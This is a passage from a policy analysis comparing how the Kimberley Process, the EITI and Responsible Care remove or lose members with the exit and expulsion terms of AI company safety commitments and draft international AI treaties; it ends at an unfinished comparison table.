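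Governments adopted the founding document in November 2002, and EU law reproduces it as the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008). The document only "recommends" its provisions, including the rule that participants should ensure that no shipment of rough diamonds comes from or goes to a non-participant. But each participating government writes this rule into its own customs law, so a country outside the scheme cannot lawfully sell rough diamonds to the main trading and cutting centres, which are in India, Belgium, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

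World trade law normally forbids governments to discriminate between trading partners in this way, so the members of the World Trade Organization granted the scheme a waiver in 2003. A scheme that offers its members only a good reputation needs no such waiver, because it does not restrict trade.

The founding document has no clause on withdrawal or expulsion. It opens participation to all who are "willing and able" to meet the requirements and calls for decisions by consensus. *Paddles for Kimberley* (2010), a set of reform proposals, explains that the scheme could work only if every major producing, trading and processing country was comfortable with it. It adds that by August 2001 the negotiators had realised they would need a method for cases where consensus failed. The final text provides only that the Chair, a role held by a different government each year, "is to conduct consultations".

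Under the Kimberley Process' *Rules of Procedure of Meetings of the Plenary* (2003), consensus means that no participant present at the meeting formally objects. The rules do not exclude an accused participant, so it can veto its own removal, which even the League of Nations had barred. It can also refuse a review mission, because the founding document requires the participant's consent.

### The removal of the Republic of Congo

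The scheme nevertheless removed a participant, the Republic of Congo, in its second year. The country, the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of Congo, was exporting about 5 million carats a year. A review mission in mid-2004 saw no sign of diamond production there and found the paperwork on the stones' origin inadequate, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *Republic of Congo Dropped from ‘Clean’ Diamond List*. Most of the diamonds had probably been smuggled in from countries at war or just emerging from war.

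Canada, then the chair, announced the removal on 9 July 2004. Global Witness, one of the groups that had exposed the trade in conflict diamonds, noted in its statement *Kimberley Process Gets Some Teeth* that Congo had agreed to the review mission. Congo's government denied that there were any grounds for its removal and demanded reinstatement.

The Chair avoided the need for consensus by issuing a new list of participants without Congo. The European Commission regulation that put the removal into EU law cites only a notice from the Chair with an updated list. The British government told parliament that it supported the decision "to expel" (Hansard, 2004). Formally, though, the Chair had applied the entry condition and taken Congo off the list because it could not meet the requirements. The Chair treated Lebanon the same way that year for failing to pass the necessary law.

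This is a clever way to remove a participant without a removal clause, but the founding document gives it little support, since it does not say who judges whether a participant still qualifies. The method worked because the evidence was overwhelming and no important participant took Congo's side.

The closed market also had a gap, because non-participants may lawfully trade with each other. Global Witness (2005) found in Lebanese customs data that Lebanon had imported $156 million of rough diamonds from Congo. If Lebanon re-exported them after it rejoined in 2005, they could re-enter the certified trade.

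The annual meeting in Brussels readmitted Congo in November 2007 (Kimberley Process, 2007). By then Congo had convinced experts that its controls were tighter, according to Diamond World's *Republic of Congo readmitted into KP*. The article also cites a Reuters report that Congo's exports had exceeded its estimated output more than a hundredfold. Of all the removals in the record, this one comes closest to working as its supporters intended, since the government accepted conditions and met them within about three years. But Congo mined few diamonds of its own. It gave up a transit trade, which smugglers could move to another country, and did not have to give up power or end a war.

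### Two cases without consensus

Participants agreed on a suspension mechanism in 2007, but the KP Civil Society Coalition notes they never defined the "serious non-compliance" that is supposed to trigger action. Two cases soon showed how much the mechanism depended on nobody objecting.

Venezuela was mining diamonds but reporting no exports, and most of its output was probably being smuggled into Brazil and Guyana. Participants could not agree to remove it. In 2008 Venezuela "separated" itself, remaining a participant but promising to stop trading in rough diamonds until it had proper controls. This avoided a vote but did not stop the smuggling.

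Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields in 2008, killing at least 200 diggers. A review mission recommended suspending Zimbabwe for at least six months, but the participants instead adopted an action plan that required monitors to approve exports. In June 2011 the Chair, by then the Democratic Republic of Congo, endorsed sales from Marange without consensus among the participants, and the campaign groups walked out of the meeting. Davidson (2016) concludes in *The Lion that Didn't Roar*, a legal study of the scheme, that the scheme needs an agreed path to expulsion for serious cases. Without a voting rule, a great deal depends on who holds the chair that year. The Chair's notice removed a country in 2004, and a Chair's decision let disputed diamonds onto the market in 2011.

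### The suspension of the Central African Republic

In March 2013 rebels overthrew the government of the Central African Republic, where armed groups had controlled diamond mines since 2010. The scheme had been set up for this kind of case. The Chair, South Africa, asked participants by letter to approve a temporary suspension. The Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on the Central African Republic* (2013) names 19 participants that supported it, including Russia and Ukraine, about a third of the scheme's membership of just over 50. The trade magazine JCK reported that nobody objected. If the rules had required approval by two-thirds of the membership, the suspension would have failed unless more of the silent participants had voted for it. Consensus by silence is easier to reach than a high voting threshold when nobody cares enough to object, but a single objection blocks it.

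The suspension took effect on 23 May and ended the country's lawful exports of rough diamonds, but the trade continued. By June 2014 participants had evidence that Central African stones were appearing in international shipments, according to the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on ensuring that diamonds from the Central African Republic* (2014).

A year later they changed the sanction. The Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on Resumption of Exports of Rough Diamonds* (2015) allowed exports from "compliant zones" once the government had set up a monitoring system. A zone had to be under government control, free of rebel interference and safe to move around in, and its diamonds had to be traceable. IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* explains that eight districts in the south-west qualified between 2016 and 2019. In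 most organisations a suspension applies to a whole country until the other members lift it. Here the government could regain market access district by district, which gave it a reason to improve control where it could, even while rebels held the rest of the country.

Progress stopped after 2019. IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic* attributes the stalemate to growing international tension and concern about Russian mercenaries from the Wagner Group, who had moved into the country's mines. In November 2024, participants lifted the whole embargo at once, requiring the country only to report on its progress at the following year's meetings.

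IPIS, a Belgian research institute that belongs to the campaigners' coalition, argues that the embargo failed to stop armed groups from profiting from diamonds and mainly hurt small-scale miners. Buyers paid miners less because the stones were risky to handle. Many miners switched to gold, which was not under sanctions and increasingly funded armed groups. The embargo may still have reduced rebels' profits from diamonds, but nobody has measured this. The harm to miners is unsurprising, because removing a country from a market first affects the people who sell there.

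### The deadlock over Russian diamonds

Russia is the world's largest producer of rough diamonds. In 2025 it mined $2.72 billion worth, or 29% of the world total of $9.23 billion, according to Jewellery Monthly's *Russia Remains Leading Rough Diamond Producer by Value in 2025*. The state owns a third of Alrosa, the main mining company. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine and its supporters wanted the Kimberley Process to examine whether diamond sales were funding the war.

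The definition of conflict diamonds covers only stones that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. Russia's diamonds belong to a recognised government, so its defenders have a good case that they fall outside the current definition. Ukraine asked only to discuss the matter, but that also needed consensus. At the end of 2023 Russia refused to accept a communiqué that mentioned the request, and the annual meeting ended without one for the first time, according to TRT World's *Kimberley process*. A Russian official accused Western countries of sabotaging cooperation for geopolitical reasons.

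Participants have since failed repeatedly to widen the definition to include violence by governments. After the November 2025 meeting, Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Fails to Expand Conflict-Diamond Definition* quoted the campaigners' coordinator as saying that "vetoes came from all sides". The EEAS complained in *Kimberley Process* (2025) that the scheme "was prevented from discussing" Russia's diamonds at all. The New Delhi meeting, which closed on 4 December 2026, again left the definition unresolved. According to the campaigners quoted in IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*, participants could not even agree whether to acknowledge the concerns about Russia. They did agree on four administrative matters, including a budget, and India, as Chair, published the results in its own name.

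Russia's size, as well as the need for consensus, makes it hard to remove. Closing a market is a powerful sanction against a small seller, but it is more expensive for everyone else when the seller is large. If participants removed Russia, the ban on trade with outsiders would cut them off from nearly a third of the world's supply. India's polishing industry would suffer heavily, whereas the loss of Congolese exports affected hardly anyone outside Congo. Russia could also sell to countries that chose to leave with it, as Congo sold to Lebanon, but on a scale that might split the market in two.

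The United States, the EU and other G7 members have banned Russian diamonds on their own authority, which required no consensus. The effect has been modest so far, with Russia's rough diamond exports falling by only 1.8% in 2025.

Now that the Central African Republic is back, the scheme designates no diamonds as conflict diamonds, as JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic* noted in 2024. IPIS expects that embargo to have been the scheme's last. If so, participants still have a valuable market to protect but no practical way to remove anyone from it.

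### Oil and mining revenues: reputation as the benefit

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) began in 2003. Member governments publish what they receive from oil, gas and mining companies, and the companies publish what they pay, so that citizens can see whether money has gone missing. In each country, a group of representatives from government, companies and civil society oversees the work. The EITI cannot shut a country out of a market, but member governments hope to look more trustworthy to investors and development banks.

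Removal follows a set procedure called validation. Assessors check a country against the published EITI Standard, and the international board decides how well it has complied. A country that falls short gets a list of corrective actions and a deadline. If it misses the deadline, the board can suspend it and may later delist it, which ends its participation. The board has about 20 members, drawn from governments, companies and civil society. It seeks consensus, but if it votes, a decision needs 13 votes, including at least a third of the members from each of the three groups. No single government can therefore block a suspension, but the company or civil society members can if nearly all of them oppose it.

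A country can ask the EITI board to review a suspension or delisting. The board must consider the facts, the EITI's integrity and whether it has treated countries consistently. If the board stands by its decision, the country can appeal to the next ordinary meeting of the EITI's members, where all three groups have delegates. Neither the Council of Europe nor the Kimberley Process offers as much recourse. However, the EITI's members usually meet only every few years, and the country stays suspended in the meantime.

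Gabon was delisted in February 2013, when the board ended its candidacy because it had not completed its validation on time. It stayed out for eight years, until IMF lending gave it a reason to return. It was readmitted in October 2021, after agreeing to an IMF programme that included a commitment to rejoin.

### Azerbaijan walks out

In 2009 Azerbaijan became the first country to meet all the EITI's requirements. Its government then tightened the rules on civil society groups, which had to register their grants and could not easily receive foreign money. The EITI board downgraded Azerbaijan to candidate status in April 2015. In October 2016 the board found that the country had made progress overall but still restricted civil society too much, and gave it about four months to take corrective actions, according to Eurasianet's *Azerbaijan, Dropping Out of Transparency Initiative, Issues Challenge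 to Foreign Investors*.

Azerbaijan had a proper hearing. Report.az's *EITI Board Meeting decides to suspend status of Azerbaijan* records that Shahmar Movsumov, the head of the state oil fund, led a delegation to the board meeting in Bogotá on 8 and 9 March 2017 and made a statement on the suspension. In the EITI's *Decision on the suspension of Azerbaijan* (2017), the board welcomed the steps the country had taken but suspended it because it had not fully carried out the actions on civil society. One remaining problem, according to JAMnews' *Azerbaijan’s membership in the prestigious international organization suspended*, was that groups had to renew their registration every two years.

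CESD's *EITI Assessment Paper* quotes Movsumov's reply, which asked the EITI to take Azerbaijan off its list of countries "immediately". The EITI announced the withdrawal with regret and did not hold Azerbaijan to any notice period. Azerbaijan therefore did not use its right to appeal. At the same meeting the board had suspended Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Solomon Islands, and none of them withdrew immediately.

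In Xalq Qazeti's *Azerbaijan considers EITI Board's decision as unfair*, Movsumov called the suspension unfair and argued that the EITI had drifted from its original purpose of revenue transparency. The complaint has some basis, because Azerbaijan did publish its revenues and the board had made its demands on civil society stricter over the years. But published accounts are of limited use if people who ask questions about them risk losing their registration or funding. Azerbaijan had also accepted the standard by which the board judged it.

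More importantly, leaving could make it harder for Azerbaijan to finance its gas exports. Development banks had come to use EITI status as an informal guide, according to bne IntelliNews' *Financing for landmark gas project at risk after Azerbaijan quits EITI*. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) and the European Investment Bank were considering up to €4.5 billion in loans for pipelines that would carry Azerbaijani gas to Europe.

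They lent anyway. In APA's *EBRD pushes on with Azerbaijan gas loan*, the EBRD's president, Suma Chakrabarti, called the episode "very, very unfortunate" and criticised the EITI's criteria. The EBRD approved $500 million that October, and the European Investment Bank approved larger loans in early 2018. European governments wanted the gas so they would depend less on Russia. The EITI has no benefit of its own to withhold, so its threat depended on the lenders' willingness to act on it.

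The threat had some effect before it failed. Azerbaijan eased some of its rules on civil society between 2015 and 2017, as the board acknowledged, perhaps because the government was still unsure how the banks would react. After Azerbaijan left and the loans went ahead, other governments with gas that Europe wanted had less reason to fear the same threat.

### Responsible Care: a scheme without sanctions

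In December 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, but the disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In a study of environmental codes, Nash observes that trade associations tend to impose them on members only where the public thinks an industry unsafe or untrustworthy. At the end of the 1980s the US Chemical Manufacturers Association began requiring its members to join a programme called Responsible Care and adopt its codes on areas such as pollution prevention, plant safety and transport. In many other countries, chemical companies can belong to the national association without taking part in the programme, according to *Voluntary Codes*, a study of private rule-making.

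American companies assessed their own progress under the codes. The association could in theory expel a company that ignored them, but it did not do so in the 1990s, and it did not publish individual members' progress.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the US government and weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Big plants and plants in dirtier branches of the industry emit more, so King and Lenox compared each plant's emissions with an estimate for a plant of its size and type.

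Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members by this measure. Emissions fell across the industry in these years, and Lenox later attributed most of the decline to public pressure and more efficient production. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

A good reputation for the chemical industry benefits every company in it, including those that spend nothing on cleaning up. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, distinguishes several ways self-regulation can go wrong. Companies may stay outside the scheme and still benefit from the industry's better reputation. Dirty companies may be especially keen to join because they gain the most from looking clean (adverse selection). Members may also make less effort once they have joined, because nobody checks (moral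 hazard).

Adverse selection could also explain the result. If the companies that joined were already those that found it hardest to clean up, their slow progress does not show that the programme held them back. Later economists tried to account for this by comparing members' plants with similar non-member plants between 1988 and 2001. They found that members' toxicity-weighted pollution was about 16% higher than it would have been without the programme, which supports King and Lenox and suggests moral hazard. However, related work found that members' plants had considerably fewer accidents. An explosion harms the company and is impossible to hide, while a member could emit more than its neighbours without the public noticing. So the programme may have helped where companies already had their own reasons to improve, but failed where only the group's reputation was at stake.

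Lenox and Jennifer Nash also compared Responsible Care with programmes in other industries. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join Responsible Care. The American forest industry's association did expel companies that would not comply with its forestry standard, and its programme tended to attract cleaner companies. The comparison covers only a few associations, which differ in many other ways, but it suggests that a credible threat of expulsion can affect who joins as well as how members behave.

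### Outside certification

The chemical association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, overhauled the programme in 2002. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie, who ran the programme, answered the criticism by pointing out that a management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party checks. The association later made certification of the management system by independent auditors a condition of membership. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a US government report that says his research with Lenox contributed directly to the reform.

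King argues there that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that they often have outsiders check compliance. Certification provides this outside check. An association of competitors is badly placed to judge one of its own members, but a failed audit gives it independent grounds for removal. Customers can also require certification in their contracts, so a company that loses its certificate may lose sales as well as its membership.

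Auditors can still certify only what the standard requires, and a management system sets out how a company organises its work without fixing a limit on its emissions. An expelled company may also go on making and selling chemicals. Expulsion would do more harm to a company if the association's members refused to trade with outsiders, as Kimberley participants do, but companies that agreed to shut out a competitor would risk breaking competition law.

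## What existing AI commitments and draft AI treaties say about leaving and removal

The American chemical association could, at least in theory, expel a company that ignored Responsible Care. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have signed several sets of safety commitments since 2024, but they do not appear to have given themselves the power to expel a signatory.

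Most of these commitments have no exit clause either. The Vienna Convention sets default rules for withdrawing from treaties that lack one, but it covers only agreements between states. A company can therefore drop a voluntary commitment immediately unless the commitment sets a notice period.

### Pledges from summits

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

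The Seoul commitments have no clause on leaving and create no body that could remove a signatory. By March 2025 only 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, and the other eight remained signatories. In a statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the commitments but argued that governments need to make companies be transparent about their plans.

A signatory can also reduce its commitment without leaving. Each company writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds, so it can loosen those thresholds later and still have a framework.

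BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six states and ten companies signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November 2026. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The declaration is open to new signatories, but BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce it. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed.

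The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented to AI executives on 4 December 2026, are looser still. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that they are not designed to shape future regulation. A company that endorses general principles does not become a member of anything, so it cannot be expelled.

### The EU's code of practice

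The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but a company that stops following it still has legal duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. The code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

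Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Act binds every company that offers general-purpose AI models in the EU, so Meta, which did not sign, has to prove its compliance by other means, as does xAI for the two chapters it did not sign. The Commission has told companies outside the code to expect more requests for information.

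None of the three chapters sets out how a signatory can leave or be removed. A company that left would lose the easier way of proving compliance but would keep all its duties under the Act. If it broke them, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and could restrict the model's sale in the EU. Before fining any company, signatory or not, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

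A company gains no new freedom by leaving the code, but only because a binding law covers the same ground. The code therefore avoids the main problem with expelling states from weapons treaties, which is that expulsion frees them from the treaty's limits.

### The White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term his government now uses for AI). According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign.

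Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

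Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also names no common auditor or testing method, so each company chooses who checks its work. This may explain why Meta could sign. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety and argued that each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

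The Accord is one page long, and press accounts of it mention no notice period, no way to remove a signatory and no hearing. The most detailed account, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), describes all four layers of the Accord. It reports that the companies will meet regularly to update their standards and that the signatories think it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

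The White House could still exclude a company informally by no longer inviting it to these meetings, much as the chair of the Kimberley Process dropped the Republic of Congo from its list. But Congo lost its main market, while an excluded AI company would lose little except some goodwill in Washington. The threat of legislation is more serious, but a law would also bind the companies that kept their promises. A company that expects its rivals to break their promises and bring about a law anyway therefore has less reason to keep its own.

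On 3 December 2026 officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, according to CNA's summary of a White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for setting up the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance. The summary mentions no consequence for missing a deadline.

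The signatories will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. Microsoft helped found the Forum but did not sign the Accord, so the Forum's members are not the same as the Accord's signatories. If a signatory missed a deadline, it would be unclear whether the Forum or the signatories should respond.

### A standards body without membership rules

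OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a more formal organisation, a standards body, as OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Most of the published detail comes from unnamed people cited in a technology news site's article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They said the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight, and had provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

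SAFA would set rules for reporting safety incidents, support outside testing of models before release, certify auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. SAFA's membership rules were still undecided in late September, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. The planners did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, but thought SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. A private body cannot impose standards on a company that has not joined, unless a law or the company's customers require them.

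Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had yet set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

FINRA's power to expel members depends on legislation. US law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so an expelled firm generally has to leave the business. The law also requires a fair procedure, and an expelled firm can appeal to the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and then to the courts. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the Commission had a chance to review the decision.

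An AI company expelled from SAFA could go on training and selling models, because no law would require membership. The founders could still give SAFA some leverage through its power to certify auditors. The Accord requires each signatory to have an outside auditor, and customers and insurers would find a SAFA-approved one more convincing. But the signatories are to hire their auditors by 31 December, and SAFA may not exist by then.

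According to 李, some people in the industry worry that SAFA could keep competitors out, especially developers of open models. An expulsion power would add to this concern, since the founders would be judging their own rivals. FINRA's outside appeals exist partly to guard against such abuse, and SAFA would have to create a similar outside appeals process by contract.

### Who would verify a slowdown

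Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going beyond safety standards to limits on the speed of AI progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps, each with a different group of participants:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
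- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
- The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

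Embedded evaluators would supply some of the evidence that a removal procedure needs. The Kimberley Process had to rely on review missions, which a participant could refuse, while an evaluator already working inside a company may notice a violation within days. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Unlike a bank, which cannot send its supervisors away, a company that has invited evaluators voluntarily can end their access unless a contract prevents this. The evaluators could then warn others that they had lost access, but they could not stop the company.

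Amodei's September proposal does not describe a procedure for removing a company that breaks its commitments. In November he proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. If such a law passed, a company could no longer leave by changing its mind and would have to move its work to another country, so withdrawal would become a question for agreements between states.

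### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding treaty on AI open to countries worldwide is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It was not yet in force at the end of 2025.

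Under Article 35 of the AI convention, a party can leave at any time without giving a reason. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month period ends, so the notice lasts between three and four months. This is shorter than the Vienna Convention's default, but a state has little to gain by leaving suddenly, because the AI convention requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and does not limit how powerful a model anyone may build.

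The parties cannot expel a state from the AI convention. However, Article 23 covers a case similar to that of Russia, which the Council of Europe removed two years before the drafters finished their work. If the Council expels a member for a serious violation of its principles, the parties may restrict that state's participation in their meetings, but the state would remain bound by the convention. The parties may also restrict a non-European state's participation if the Committee of Ministers breaks off relations with it on similar grounds. Non-members have no vote in the Committee, so the United States, for example, could not vote on such a decision about itself.

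Article 23 does not set a majority for restricting a party or provide for a hearing. The parties must adopt rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force, and those rules could fill both gaps.

### Draft treaties that would limit AI development

Researchers have also drafted agreements that would limit how powerful AI systems can become. Exit terms matter more in these agreements because a state could gain a great deal by leaving.

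*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². States would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia chip) in a monitored facility. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect many ordinary data centres.

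The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. While they were the only members, neither could remove the other by majority vote. The coalition would respond to violations with sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt the dangerous project. These measures would work whether or not the violator was still a member, and none would release it from the agreement.

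Article XV of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a state withdraw on the same "extraordinary events" ground as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but with twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year, the state would have to let inspectors confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It would have to transfer its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to approved control or make them permanently unusable.

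A state that has left also remains subject to "protective actions" by the others if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. The draft makes this easier to establish by treating any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. If the parties applied this definition to a former member, that state could have almost no more freedom to train large models than it had before leaving, despite having lost its seat.

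Finke proposes a looser agreement to cap the computing power that states may use to train a model. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also leave because of extraordinary events on four months' notice. Finke does not propose a procedure for expelling a violator and relies mainly on the damage to its reputation.

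In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) focus on stopping a dangerous project rather than punishing the state behind it. Under their conditional treaty, models above a computing-power threshold would have to pass audits, and an international network of government AI safety institutes could pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable. Their summary of the treaty does not mention withdrawal or expulsion, or specify what vote the institutes would need to order a pause.

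Pausing a project has an advantage over expelling its country, because the developer remains under inspection and can resume work once it has fixed the problem. But a pause needs a fair hearing at least as much as an expulsion does, since tests of AI models often leave room for doubt. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as warning that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe a disagreement among researchers about the burden of proof. Righetti wants tests that would clearly convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil think the developer should have to provide evidence that it is safe. The choice would decide many cases, because a developer that cannot prove its model safe would lose only under Miotti and Wasil's rule.

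### Twelve months or four

| | Council of Europe convention | Draft treaty on superintelligence | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Reason for leaving | None needed | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | Three to four months | Twelve months | Four months |
| Duties before leaving | None beyond the convention's own | Give up large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | None beyond the agreement's own |
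| After leaving | Free of the convention | Still subject to protective actions | Free of the cap |

Finke derived the four-month notice period from the time it takes to build a data centre. If a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a facility for them, the members need to be free of the cap before that state can catch up. The fastest plan for the largest kind of data centre was to build it in 12 months, but one company had completed a frontier facility in about four. A longer notice period could leave the members tied to the cap while the outsider was already training.

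This calculation assumes that members detect construction immediately. If they discover the site after two months, a four-month notice period ends two months after the fastest possible builder has finished. The outsider would still need time to train its model, so the delay might not matter much. Finke also acknowledges that construction could speed up, and that members with good surveillance of other countries' chips might foresee the threat and could accept a longer notice period.

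A broader argument for easy exit is that governments may change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI more quickly than about most subjects. Finke argues that they will prefer an agreement they can leave, and that a state with no lawful way out of an agreement is more likely to violate it. Other states can respond more easily to an open withdrawal than to a secret project, because they know about the withdrawal and have some time to prepare.

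Supporters of making exit difficult worry that the whole agreement could easily fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Because they believe superintelligence could cause human extinction, they think other states could not wait until a departing member had done damage before punishing it. On this view, letting members leave on short notice, free of all obligations, would defeat the agreement's purpose.

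The two sides differ less in principle than the notice periods suggest. Finke would include no exit clause at all if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, which is stricter than the draft treaty, since that always allows withdrawal. Scher and colleagues can propose strict terms because they expect the coalition to persuade nearly every state to join and to suppress dangerous projects in the rest. Both positions therefore depend mainly on whether the members could stop an outsider. If they could, they would have little reason to leave to compete with it.

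Finke bases the stricter option partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of the major powers' fleets. The treaty is better evidence for a fixed term than for a ban on leaving. Any party could end it with two years' notice, but not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone at the earliest possible date, after restraining its members for about 14 years.

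Leaving out an exit clause might not prevent withdrawal either. Finke suggests that a state could invoke the Vienna Convention's rule on fundamental change of circumstances if an outsider gained a real chance of overtaking the members. The argument would be weak because negotiators who had discussed rivals outside the agreement would have foreseen the change. Ukraine's claim about landmines is weak for the same reason.

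The draft treaty's strict terms have a different problem. The twelve-month notice period matters much less than the surrender of chips. Only a state that still has its clusters can race ahead as soon as the notice period ends, however long that period is. The year mainly gives inspectors time to find and remove the chips.

But the surrender rule makes the right to leave useless to the state with the best reason to use it, because a government that feared an outside rival would have to disarm before it could respond. A government that wanted to build superintelligence itself would probably refuse to hand over its chips, as North Korea would have refused to hand over its reactor. The rule would still have some value in that case, because the refusal would be a clear violation, visible months before the withdrawal took effect. The other members would have to be willing to act on it, though,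 and if the violator were the United States or China, they would be confronting one of the two powers that were supposed to lead enforcement.

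## What the cases share, where they differ, and what the wider evidence shows

No draft AI treaty has been tested by a member that wanted to leave or one that the others wanted to remove. Older organisations and voluntary schemes have dealt with both, under very different rules. Where a body cannot remove a member, the table gives its rules on suspension instead.

| Body | Notice to leave | Strongest sanction and its ground | Who decides | Hearing | What survives | Use |
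|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
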